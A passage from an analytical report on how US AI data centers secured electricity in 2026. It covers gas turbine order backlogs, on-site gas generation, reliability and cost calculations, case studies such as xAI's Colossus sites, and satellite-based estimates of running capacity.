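In the first half of 2026, customers signed contracts with GE Vernova for 41 GW of gas turbines, while the company shipped only about 7 GW. Most of the new contracts were reservations. Customers turned 10 GW of reservations into firm orders during the second quarter, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026), but the total reserved still grew by 7 GW. About 17 GW of the 20 GW signed that quarter must therefore have been new reservations.

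The total reached 122 GW at the end of September. In its October results, GE Vernova (2026) forecast at least 130 GW by the end of the year. In December, Strazik raised the forecast for new contracts in the fourth quarter from at least 13 GW to 15–20 GW. After shipments of about 5 GW, that would put the year-end total at 132–137 GW. He expected at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, at least 90 GW of it firm, and said the company would then be effectively sold out through 2032.

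The other two large manufacturers publish less comparable figures. Ridder (2026), in *Siemens Energy über Markterwartungen bei Neugeschäft und Gewinn*, reports that Siemens Energy received orders for 102 gas turbines between October and December 2025, more than half its total for the whole previous fiscal year. The number of turbines is a poor guide to capacity because the company's models range from a few megawatts to almost 600 MW. Orders in its gas business rose 46% to €32.8 billion in the full fiscal year ending in September 2026, according to the Turkish news report *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*. Its total backlog of €164 billion also includes grid equipment and wind turbines.

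Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2026) signed contracts for 31 large gas turbines between April and December 2025, up from 16 in the same months of 2024. By September 2026, delivery slots for 2029 and 2030 were tight, according to Tsukui. A customer turned away by one manufacturer was therefore unlikely to get a turbine much sooner from another.

### Who is buying

In mid-2026, GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract to about 100 customers in 26 countries. Data centers accounted for about 20%, or 23 GW, and the rest was for what the company calls traditional customers. The 20% probably understates the effect of AI because it covers only contracts that explicitly support data centers. A utility that buys a turbine because data centers are raising local demand would presumably count as a traditional customer.

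Turbines and grid equipment for data centers made up about €15 billion, or 9.1%, of Siemens Energy's backlog, according to TASR's *Zisk koncernu Siemens Energy sa viac ako zdvojnásobil*. The share is lower partly because Siemens Energy's backlog covers its whole business.

It is harder to determine how much of this equipment will go to the United States. GE Vernova attributed its increase from 62 to 83 GW in late 2025 mainly to US demand, with further contracts in the Middle East, Vietnam and Taiwan. In the first quarter of 2026, GE Vernova (2026) also named buyers in Mexico, Brazil and Canada, and it added Qatar in the second. Siemens Energy's US orders rose 71% in fiscal 2026 to €27.7 billion, about 41% of its new orders across all divisions. American data centers are thus competing with US utilities and with countries expanding their own grids.

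### How long is the queue?

GE Vernova had 122 GW under contract at the end of September 2026, which would take about six years to deliver at 20 GW a year. The company plans to raise output, which would shorten the wait. The next table is based on output of 20 GW in 2027, rising evenly to 30 GW in 2030.

| Period | Output (GW) | Remaining at end (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | 5 | 117 |
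| 2027 | 20 | 97 |
| 2028 | 23 | 74 |
| 2029 | 27 | 47 |
| 2030 | 30 | 17 |
| 2031 | 30 | 0, by about July |

The planned expansion therefore saves a little over a year. Under the same output assumptions, production totals about 140 GW between 2028 and 2032, close to the 150 GW that Strazik equated with being sold out through 2032.

The real schedule differs from this simple model in several ways. Customers choose delivery dates to suit their projects, so GE Vernova was already selling delivery slots for 2032 while it still had some for 2030 and 2031. A buyer might therefore get an earlier slot than the table implies, or take over a cancelled one. Late castings or slow factory machines would delay deliveries. The model also treats all capacity as interchangeable, although the total includes smaller turbines based on jet engines (aeroderivatives), which GE Vernova can deliver sooner.

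The biggest thing a shipment date leaves out is the time before the turbine first produces power. Strazik said that a heavy-duty turbine could need another 18 months at the site, and that units shipped in 2030 and 2031 would start up in 2032 and 2033. Builders must install the turbine, connect the gas supply and, for a combined-cycle plant, construct the steam system. Builders are also short of capacity. Strazik said that customers were using aeroderivative turbines to gain time while they secured construction contractors for the early 2030s, and that some were discussing whether Southeast Asian contractors could build plants elsewhere. Even if GE Vernova could deliver every turbine two years early, many would probably have to wait for a construction crew.

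### What a new gas plant costs

Turbine prices have risen with demand. GE Vernova's equipment orders in the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more per kilowatt than those of late 2025, partly because customers bought more aeroderivatives and more of the other equipment for combined-cycle plants. Strazik put the increase at 10–20% on a comparable basis. Mitsubishi Heavy's contract prices rose about 20% in a year, which Tsukui blamed on labor, materials, supply chains and interest rates.

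The cost of whole plants has risen much more. John Ketchum, the chief executive of the power company NextEra Energy, said in 2025 that it had built its last gas plant in 2022 for $785 per kW and that the same plant would now cost $2,400. A newer project is more expensive still. The Japanese investment company SoftBank plans a 9.2 GW gas plant in Ohio for $33 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*:

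$33 billion ÷ 9.2 million kW ≈ $3,600 per kW

These are different projects, and the Ohio budget may include items that the NextEra figures leave out, so comparing them does not show that costs rose by half between 2025 and 2026. NextEra is also a major builder of wind and solar farms, which compete with gas. But a 10–20% rise in turbine prices is far too small to explain the increase since 2022, and construction must account for much of it.

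Utilities have to justify such costs to regulators and customers, but a data center developer can lose more money by waiting. Paying $3,600 per kW instead of $2,400 adds $1.2 billion for 1 GW, and idle computing equipment at a site of that size loses that much value in about three and a half months. A developer would therefore gain from paying the higher price if it brought power at least four months sooner.

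### Real scarcity or excess reservations?

That calculation also gives developers a reason to reserve more turbines than they need. Manufacturers regularly charge tens of millions of dollars per gigawatt for a reservation, Tom's Hardware reports, which is a small fraction of 1% of the data center's cost. As with requests for grid connections, total reservations can greatly exceed what developers will build.

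SoftBank reserved more than 13 GW of turbines, nearly 50% more than it needed, according to Jolyen in *SoftBank Reports $3.7 Billion Loss From Excess AI Power Equipment Orders*. In November 2026 it reported losing about $2.9 billion on advance payments it could not recover and $880 million on contract changes. Peter Gardett, who runs the energy intelligence company Noreva, said developers effectively had to overbook to get earlier deliveries.

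SoftBank had paid about $9.5 billion in advance, or roughly $730 million per gigawatt. This is many times the usual reservation fee, so much of the money was probably for equipment it had already ordered. SoftBank also kept its main project. Strazik said in December that GE Vernova still had a contract for just under 8 GW at a single site in Ohio and had collected more than half of the contract's value.

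If other customers overbooked at the same rate, about a third of all reservations would be surplus. Removing a third of the 63 GW reserved in mid-2026 would cut 21 GW from the queue and move the date in the table from mid-2031 to late 2030. Even with no reservations, the 53 GW of firm orders in mid-2026 would fill GE Vernova's planned production until about the end of 2028.

Other evidence suggests the scarcity is real. Prices kept rising while customers turned reservations into orders, and GE Vernova expected firm orders to exceed reservations by the end of 2026. GE Vernova raised its forecast for new contracts about three weeks after SoftBank announced its losses. UA.News' *SoftBank lost more than $3 billion on gas turbine orders* reports TechCrunch's view that mass cancellations are unlikely, though this type of plant may spread more slowly than SoftBank expected.

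The evidence of scarcity is strongest for deliveries before 2029, because firm orders fill most of those slots. It is weaker for the early 2030s, when many of the contracts are reservations for projects that still lack a builder or a pipeline. Customers could drop these reservations if the AI boom slowed. Even GE Vernova's Strazik, who was confident that contracts would keep growing through 2027, warned that the industry had never experienced a market like this one.

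### Which turbines could supply power by the end of 2026?

A heavy-duty turbine that needed 18 months at the site had to leave the factory by about June 2025 to supply power by the end of 2026. Before the boom, manufacturers usually delivered a large turbine about two years after the order, so the buyer would have had to order it by about mid-2023. That was months after ChatGPT's release and before most AI companies were planning gigawatt sites. A simpler plant without a steam system could start sooner, which might move the latest order date into 2024.

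By the end of 2025, new customers had no such option. At an investor event that December, GE Vernova (2025) offered temporary "bridge" power immediately but heavy-duty turbines only at the end of the decade. SoftBank began reserving turbines around late 2024, and GE Vernova does not expect shipments to the Ohio site to increase much until 2028 and 2029. Part of that wait is due to the project's own schedule, because construction will not start until early 2027.

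Little of the new heavy-duty turbine capacity that started up in 2026 could have gone directly to data centers. Those turbines would mostly have shipped between mid-2024 and mid-2025. At 3 GW a quarter, GE Vernova would have shipped about 12 GW worldwide in that year, including smaller turbines. If data centers had received 20% of it, their share in the later contracts, they would have gained 2.4 GW. This is a rough upper estimate, and the true figure was probably much lower because these orders came before most of the AI demand. Other new turbines could still have helped data centers by supplying the grid.

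None of the 122 GW of turbines under contract at the end of September 2026 had shipped, so they could have powered almost no computing that year. Faster turbine production in 2026 would have added power mainly from 2027 onward. Aeroderivative turbines were the exception, because they can start running about six months after shipment. GE Vernova shipped 16 of them between April and June 2026, early enough to be running by December.

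## How did developers get power without waiting for the grid?

Many developers built power plants on their own side of the electricity meter, which the industry calls behind-the-meter generation. Some of these sites also draw from the grid, and others have no connection to it. A common plan, called bridge power, is to run the data center from the plant until a grid connection is ready, then keep the plant as backup.

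Most of these plants burn gas. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects, searched permits and equipment deals for 46 sites in early 2026. According to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, about 75% of the generating equipment it could identify ran on gas. Many developers mentioned renewables in press releases, but almost none planned to build any soon.

### Smaller machines with shorter waits

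Most of these projects use smaller machines, so the shortage of large turbines held them back less than one might expect. Aeroderivative turbines are based on jet engines. Small industrial turbines work in a similar way but run cooler, which makes them less efficient but cheaper to service. Reciprocating engines have pistons, like car engines, and an 11 MW model can be more than 45 feet long. Fuel cells convert gas to electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

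The table shows how they compared in late 2025. Its figures come mainly from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm sells data on chips, data centers and their power supply, so it benefits from interest in this market.

| Equipment | One unit | Lead time | Cost per kW | Efficiency | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
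| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 | Good at full output, poor below it | Disruptive overhauls, though some vendors swap the core |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | Lower than aeroderivatives | Cheaper than aeroderivatives |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | Better than turbines at 50–80% of full output | Frequent but predictable |
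| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | Shorter than for turbines | $3,000–4,000 | About 49–57% | New cell stacks every 5–6 years |

Installing an aeroderivative turbine takes two to four weeks, according to Pandey and colleagues. The six months from shipment to operation mentioned earlier presumably also includes preparing and connecting the site. Large piston engines are heavier and can take up to 10 months to install.

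As waits for turbines grew, developers turned to piston engines, which few utilities buy and which need much less of the special alloy used in turbine blades. By September 2026, 22 manufacturers had each won orders for hundreds of megawatts of off-grid data center equipment, up from 12 a year earlier, according to another SemiAnalysis report, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

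The drawback of small engines is that a large plant needs many of them. A 2 GW plant of 5 MW engines would need about 500, including spares. If each needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, crews would service about 40 engines a week. The engines also need larger overhauls, the first after about two and a half years for one Caterpillar design.

Fuel cells emit far less nitrogen oxide than engines or turbines, which makes air permits easier to get, and crews can install them in weeks. But they cost about twice as much and take about two days to start from cold, so they make poor backups. SemiAnalysis analyst Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros described that weakness in a 2026 Latitude Media episode but was otherwise very positive about Bloom Energy, the main supplier and one of the episode's sponsors.

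Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, pipeline or combustion permit. In Sparks, Nevada, the developer Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials have run a small data center since June 2025 on 12 MW of panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. This setup is hard to scale up because a steady 1 GW load needs at least 4 GW of panels if they average a quarter of their peak output, plus enough storage for nights and cloudy days. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) says renewables play an "extremely limited role" at such sites because of their land use and because operators cannot turn up their output on demand.

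### Why an isolated site needs spare units

A large grid has thousands of generators, so the loss of one rarely matters. US grid power is available about 99.93% of the time on average, or roughly six hours of outages a year. A site with its own plant has to buy spare units to come close to that reliability.

The next table shows why, using a data center that needs 200 MW. It assumes that each generator works 95% of the time and that breakdowns and maintenance at one generator are unrelated to those at another. The last column gives the chance that enough generators are working to supply 200 MW.

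| Generators | Total capacity | Full supply available |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 30 MW | 210 MW | 69.8% of the time |
| 8 of 30 MW | 240 MW | 94.3% |
| 9 of 30 MW | 270 MW | 99.2% |
| 10 of 30 MW | 300 MW | 99.9% |
| 3 of 100 MW | 300 MW | 99.3% |

Ten small turbines would fall short of demand for about 9 hours a year, compared with about 64 hours for three large turbines with the same total capacity. This is one reason developers accept the lower efficiency of small turbines. These estimates don't account for pipeline failures, which would stop every turbine at once and add to the hours of shortfall.

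Pandey and colleagues suggest nine 30 MW turbines for a site of this size, or 10 to 11 in hot climates, where turbines produce less. The largest example is in Shackelford County, Texas, where OpenAI's data center has 1.4 GW of IT power and its supplier VoltaGrid is providing 2.3 GW of engines. If peak demand is 1.3 times IT power, the site would need about 1.8 GW, and the engines would exceed that by roughly a quarter. Pandey and colleagues assume more power for cooling in the Texas heat and put spares at only 10–17%.

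Some customers now accept less reliable power, so they need fewer spare generators. Many of the data centers Meta builds for itself aim for 99% availability, which allows up to 88 hours of downtime a year, and have no backup generators, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). Hardware faults already stop large training clusters fairly often, so a few more interruptions matter less than they would for a bank or a hospital.

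### Loads that change faster than generators can

The chips in a training run work in step, so their power use jumps together during heavy calculation and drops when they exchange results or save their progress. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts on a cluster of only 24,000 GPUs.

Gas and coal plants typically change their output by 5 to 50 MW a minute, according to *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025). Even at 50 MW a minute, a plant would need 24 seconds to follow a 20 MW swing in demand. Until it catches up, the energy has to come from the momentum of its spinning parts. Thousands of machines share the swing on a large grid, so each slows down only slightly. An isolated site has only a few turbines to absorb it. If they slow down or speed up too much, the frequency of the current drifts and protective equipment disconnects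 them.

Repeated swings in power use can also damage turbines and generators. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, power use changed by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Holbrook and colleagues report that such oscillations twist the shafts between turbines and generators and shorten their lives. In response, xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries, which can charge or discharge almost instantly. The batteries absorb the swings so that the turbines can run more steadily.

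A two-hour battery cost $380–800 million per gigawatt in 2024. Heavy flywheels are another option. Engineers can also program the chips to do useless calculations when their power use dips, but at a gigawatt site that wastes tens of millions of dollars of electricity a year.

Emissions are another constraint. Many modern gas turbines burn cleanly only above about half of their full output, so a sudden drop in load can push them below that level and put them at risk of violating their permits.

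Sites that rely on fuel cells or solar power may also produce too little current during a short circuit to trip their circuit breakers. An engine or turbine delivers five to ten times its normal current during a short circuit, but the electronics of batteries, solar panels and fuel cells limit them to about 1.2 to 2 times. These sites may therefore need synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that can supply the extra current.

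Suppliers tend to play down the extra equipment their systems need. Bloom has claimed that its fuel cells can handle changing loads without any, but Holbrook and colleagues heard from industry contacts that Bloom pairs them with supercapacitors, which store energy for very short periods, rated at about two-thirds of the fuel cells' power. At that ratio, a 2.45 GW plant that Oracle plans in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors. The largest existing supercapacitor installation has 58 MW.

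### What six months of delay costs

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, mainly because of the spare units. Whether that matters depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose a site with 1 GW of facility power costs $32 billion, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate, and grid power costs $80 per MWh:

yearly power bill = 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $80 ≈ $0.7 billion

six months of idle equipment = $32 billion ÷ 5 years × 0.5 years = $3.2 billion

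Doubling the price of power adds $0.7 billion a year, so a six-month delay costs as much as about four and a half years of that increase.

This calculation assumes that the site runs at full load, that everything in it loses value evenly over five years, and that all the equipment has arrived and is waiting for power. Five years is clearly too short for buildings and cooling systems. For the computing hardware alone, at the $340 million a month calculated earlier, six months of delay costs about $2 billion, enough to cover the extra cost of on-site power for nearly three years. The case for on-site power therefore still holds, and it would be stronger if sites cost $50 billion per gigawatt, the figure Eliahou Ontiveros gave Latitude Media.

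A doubled electricity price is also enough to pay for the plant. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an isolated power plant costs about $5 billion per GW of IT power, or $3.8 billion per GW of facility power. Even if the developer recovers that cost within five years, the plant costs about $88 per MWh before interest, which leaves $72 of the doubled price of $160 for fuel and maintenance.

The assumption about idle equipment is harder to defend, because a developer who sees a delay coming can postpone its chip deliveries or install the chips at another site. It then loses the profit from earlier computing, and estimates of that profit vary widely. SemiAnalysis valued 1 GW at $10–12 billion a year in late 2025, based on renting out the computing, and at up to $100 billion in September 2026, based on selling access to a leading model. A site used for training earns nothing directly. But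 even at the lower figure, six months of revenue would be $5–6 billion, so most developers with a paying customer would choose the more expensive power.

### Colossus 1 and 2: turbines across the state line

In 2024, xAI, which SpaceX now owns, built its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis in 122 days. It avoided the queue for turbines by renting 16 MW machines that were small enough to travel on ordinary trucks from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. It also brought in 34 truck-mounted engines from VoltaGrid.

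Colossus 1, the best-known example of a company bypassing the grid, was drawing 150 MW from the grid less than a year after xAI requested it. The utility could connect it so quickly partly because xAI had agreed to reduce its demand when the grid was short of power. Its on-site generators have since become backups.

Colossus 2 relied much more on its own power. By the time xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis in March 2025, its first turbines had drawn strong local opposition. In July, an affiliate bought a former power plant site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators let temporary turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit. By September, seven 35 MW turbines were running and xAI was building power lines to carry their output to Memphis, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). In March 2026, Mississippi approved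 a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

The civil rights organization NAACP sued in April, arguing that xAI needed permits before installing the first turbines. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines with 495 MW of capacity in its complaint and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged total at more than 5,000 tons. Both figures are far above the 250-ton threshold for a full federal review of this type of plant, but the court has not yet ruled on the emissions.

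xAI argued that the turbines were exempt because they stood on trailers and were therefore mobile. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge rejected that argument and let the case proceed. The Justice Department had also tried to stop the suit, as Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports. In early November, the NAACP's request for an immediate order against the plant was still pending. The ruling came more than a year after the turbines started, so xAI had already gained the time it wanted.

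xAI's orders were larger than its installed fleet. By late 2025, it had contracts for about 1.1 GW from Solaris, some of it not due until 2027, and had ordered another 1.9 GW from the Korean manufacturer Doosan. In June 2026, Cleanview used satellite images to count nearly 60 turbines at the Memphis and Southaven sites, with a combined capacity of 1.5 GW. That is about twice what the NAACP's April count for Southaven and Solaris's roughly 240 MW at Colossus 1 would suggest. xAI may have added turbines in between, and the complaint gave only a minimum. In any case, 1.5 GW is the capacity of the installed machines, and their actual output would be lower because some are spares.

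### Stargate Abilene and Meta's Prometheus

Stargate Abilene, the Texas data center that Crusoe built for Oracle and OpenAI, runs mainly on grid power. Its on-site plant has five aeroderivative turbines from GE Vernova and five industrial turbines from Caterpillar's Solar Turbines brand. Together, the ten turbines can generate 360 MW, or 30% of the site's planned 1.2 GW.

Crusoe used the turbines as bridge power and planned to keep them as backup, which saved it from buying diesel generators. It also needed few spare units because the first buildings were for training. Pandey and colleagues described all ten turbines as deployed by December 2025, but did not report how much they ran. Abilene shows that even a modest plant can bring the first buildings into use sooner, while the rest of the site still depends on the grid.

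Meta saved time at Prometheus, its training cluster in New Albany, Ohio, by putting up lightweight, tent-like structures between two data centers that already had substations. It had no time to build a third substation, so it ran new lines from the existing two. Eliahou Ontiveros told Latitude Media that this added no generation or transmission capacity, and that Meta would have to reduce its computing on the hottest days.

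For a longer-term supply, Meta hired the pipeline company Williams to build two 200 MW power plants. One, Socrates South, combines 15 small turbines of three models with 15 piston engines. Together they can generate 306 MW, so the plant can still deliver 200 MW when some units fail or need maintenance. Pandey and colleagues conclude from the mix that Williams took whatever equipment it could get on time, although a uniform fleet would have been easier to maintain.

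Satellite images showed Socrates South at an advanced stage in November 2025, but in mid-2026 Eliahou Ontiveros still described Meta as building its on-site plants. Neither source shows that the plants were running. SemiAnalysis wrote in June that the Ohio campus is designed never to connect to PJM's grid. Since the tents first ran on grid power, that claim can apply only to the parts of the campus that the new plants will supply.

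### How much was ordered and how much was running?

National totals for behind-the-meter power differ by a factor of more than 30, mostly because they count projects at different stages. A developer can announce a plant without buying anything. Equipment on firm order may not arrive for years, and an installed generator may still lack gas or a permit.

BloombergNEF's count is the broadest, with 165 GW of gas plants proposed alongside US data centers. According to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026), the count is not a forecast of what will be built. Cleanview's latest figures, from October, appear in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). SemiAnalysis counts only binding orders for equipment that will power AI data centers directly.

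| Stage in autumn 2026 | GW | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants proposed alongside data centers | 165 | EconoTimes |
| Announced behind-the-meter gas plants | 115 | Newsroom America |
| Firm equipment orders | 75 | Holbrook and colleagues |
| Under construction | 15.8 | Newsroom America |
| Operating | 4.9 | Newsroom America |

Only 4% of the announced capacity was operating. Plants operating or under construction totaled 20.7 GW, a little over a quarter of SemiAnalysis's figure for firm orders, so most of the ordered equipment was probably still on manufacturers' production schedules. Developers had placed about 20 GW of those orders between April and June.

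SemiAnalysis also expected on-site plants to supply about 3 GW of IT power by the end of 2026. This is consistent with Cleanview's 4.9 GW, because generators must also power cooling and include spares. At the Shackelford County ratio of 2.3 GW of generators for 1.4 GW of IT power, 3 GW of IT power would need about 4.9 GW of generators. The two firms use different methods, so the close match makes both figures more credible.

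Developers added their own power plants faster in 2026 than Cleanview had expected. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, published in June, counted 2 GW of these plants in operation and forecast 3 GW by the end of the year. Cleanview's count passed 3 GW by October, though its newer tracker may include plants that it had previously missed. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* mentions that one of the country's largest such plants started up with almost no media attention.

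Cleanview's June forecast for 2027 ranged from 5 GW, if many projects ran late, to 13 GW, if every project with a signed tenant met its schedule. The 5 GW figure now looks too low, since 4.9 GW was already running more than a year before the deadline.

SemiAnalysis made a much higher forecast in June 2026, with behind-the-meter plants powering well over half of the data center capacity added in the US from 2028 and the total possibly passing 40 GW that year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reason that new power plants will add only about 15 GW a year of capacity that the grid can rely on at peak times. They forecast that data centers will grow by 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030, so on-site plants would have to cover most of the shortfall.

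This forecast depends heavily on demand continuing to grow at that rate. It also assumes that few data centers will agree to use less power at peak times, although according to the same report such flexibility could free tens of gigawatts. Shayle Kann, the investor who interviewed Eliahou Ontiveros for Latitude Media, expected the grid to add about 35 GW of dependable capacity a year by 2027 or 2028, and thought transmission equipment was the tighter limit. The orders support the direction of SemiAnalysis's forecast, but the total for 2028 could be far lower if projects are delayed by a year.

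### Why many projects may fail or arrive late

Most large data center proposals shrink or disappear. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, has followed more than 350 proposals worldwide for sites above 100 MW. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), it expects developers to build half of them and half of those to reach their planned power, so only 25% of the total would come into use. At that rate, about 29 GW of Cleanview's 115 GW would come into use. This is a rough estimate because Uptime's list includes many grid-connected sites.

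Some proposals never get a customer. Fermi America says that its 11 GW project in Amarillo, Texas, is under construction, but Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months. The company had no tenant, so it could not raise the money to build. Amazon's planned 7.65 GW plant in West Texas has a committed owner and a state air permit, and AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reports that crews had begun clearing the land by August. The plant could still supply no power in 2026.

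Permits are a weak sign of progress because they can be cheap. One Texas developer paid $900 and waited less than four weeks for a permit covering 560 MW of fuel cells. For turbines and engines, however, they can be a serious obstacle. With good pollution controls, a gas plant emits about 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh, so a 250 MW plant running all year emits:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g ≈ 219 metric tons, or 241 US tons

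At about 260 MW, it would exceed the 250-ton limit and need the full federal review, which can add years. The limit is lower in areas that already have poor air, such as those around Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons a year.

Several of these problems combined at Project Jupiter, the Oracle site in New Mexico that will serve OpenAI. Its developer first proposed two separate turbine plants, each with operating limits that kept its emissions just below 250 tons. The state received more than 7,000 public comments, and in April 2026 the developer withdrew the plan and switched to fuel cells. In August, the state's supreme court paused the new permit process, and the pipeline due that month still had no approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power only in mid-2028.

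Gas contracts can also show how much of a proposed project a developer is actually preparing to build. In Texas, the developer Nexus has applied for a permit for 5,230 MW of generation at its Hubbard campus, but its gas contract would supply only about 750 MW, roughly the capacity of the engines it has ordered.

Construction labor is another limit. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the US will be short of 288,000 data center construction workers in 2027. Installing piston engines takes electricians, who are also needed to build the data center next to the power plant. Fuel cells need fewer specialists, but as of late 2025 the largest fuel cell plants in operation had capacities of only tens of megawatts.

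There is less evidence on reliability than on delays. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, and xAI's turbines have powered large clusters for longer, but neither company has published how often its power failed. Holbrook and colleagues mention frequent industry talk of reliability problems but give no figures. Suppliers' claims are weak evidence because they sell the equipment and often the service contract. The first good test of a gigawatt site without a grid connection will probably be in Shackelford County, where OpenAI was about to start operations in September 2026 with more than 500 engines.

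Equipment from a failed project can still be used elsewhere. Developers have begun to resell turbines and delivery slots, in one case for 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included. A buyer with a site, a permit and a gas supply may then start years earlier than it could with a new order. Cancelled projects therefore reduce the total built by less than the reported losses, as long as other developers are ready to use the machines.

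## How much AI computing capacity was running by late 2026, and how late was it?

At the start of December 2026, the five largest AI data centers in the United States had a combined IT power of about 4.4 GW, two and a half times as much as in mid-January. Three of them reached 1 GW of facility power two to four months later than forecast, and the other two had not reached it. These figures rely on Epoch AI's estimates, because owners rarely disclose how much of a site is running.

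### Measuring a data center from a satellite

Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building is a good guide to the power used inside it. Epoch AI counts the chillers, cooling towers and fans in satellite images and estimates how much heat they can remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

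The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. To convert IT power to facility power, Epoch AI usually multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for other owners. The average multiplier across all the sites it tracks is 1.3.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling from these measurements. The water flow listed in a permit works out to about 212 MW.

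Chip counts give a more reliable estimate, when a company discloses them. SpaceX's stock market filing describes three stages of equipment at Colossus 2, with server power of about 210, 220 and 400 MW. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, analysts apply the usual 1.14 allowance for equipment outside the servers:

(210 + 220 + 400) MW × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW of IT power

They also checked the result against estimates based on the site's cooling equipment (about 850 MW) and gas turbines (about 900 MW). No such check is possible at New Carlisle, because Amazon cools the chips there with outside air and the buildings have no visible cooling units.

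It is harder to tell when a building starts running. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes the building starts 150 days after workers finish the roof, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

Epoch AI's cooling model gave results between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Four in five sites listed at 1,000 MW would therefore have between about 710 and 1,400 MW.

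Estimates based on satellite images can overstate running capacity, as happened at Abilene. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the site at 0.6 GW of facility power because four of its eight buildings appeared to be operating. Five days later, Oracle, which owns the chips, wrote that 200 MW was operational. That matched the IT power of only two buildings, so Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 GW. The other two buildings had looked complete in satellite images since March, but the images don't show whether the computers inside are installed and running.

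Owners' announcements can be even less accurate. In January 2026, xAI presented Colossus 2 as the first gigawatt-scale AI cluster, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches world’s first Gigawatt AI supercluster*. Epoch AI estimates its IT power that month at 239 MW, or just over 300 MW of facility power. The IT figure comes directly from the server power that SpaceX later gave for the first stage.

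### The largest sites

In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed New Carlisle first, with 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW. The table shows Epoch AI's newest ranking, with facility power calculated as 1.3 times IT power.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
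|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,620 | 1.48 million |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 1,350 | 0.82 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,070 | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 880 | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 830 | 0.77 million |

Some of this capacity is in the ranking only because a projected start date has passed. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, or 618 MW, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* extrapolates their November 1 date from the pace of earlier buildings. The date for the last 205 MW at Prometheus is based on project documents that scheduled two gas plants for completion in late 2026. Epoch AI dated the last 127 MW at New Carlisle by its roof rule, plus a few extra months. If none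 of this capacity had started, the five sites would have had 3.9 GW instead of 4.4 GW.

Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power. The US total is smaller, because some of these sites are in Malaysia, China and other countries. The list also leaves out many data centers below 100 MW. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. If the missing chips use as much power per unit of computing capacity as the listed ones, the world total would be about 34 GW of IT power, with a range of 20 to 52 GW.

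### Why computing capacity grows faster than power

The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its power has grown more slowly. In June 2025 the largest site was New Carlisle, with 398 MW of IT power, compared with 340 MW for the completed Colossus 1 in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The growth from then until early December 2026 was:

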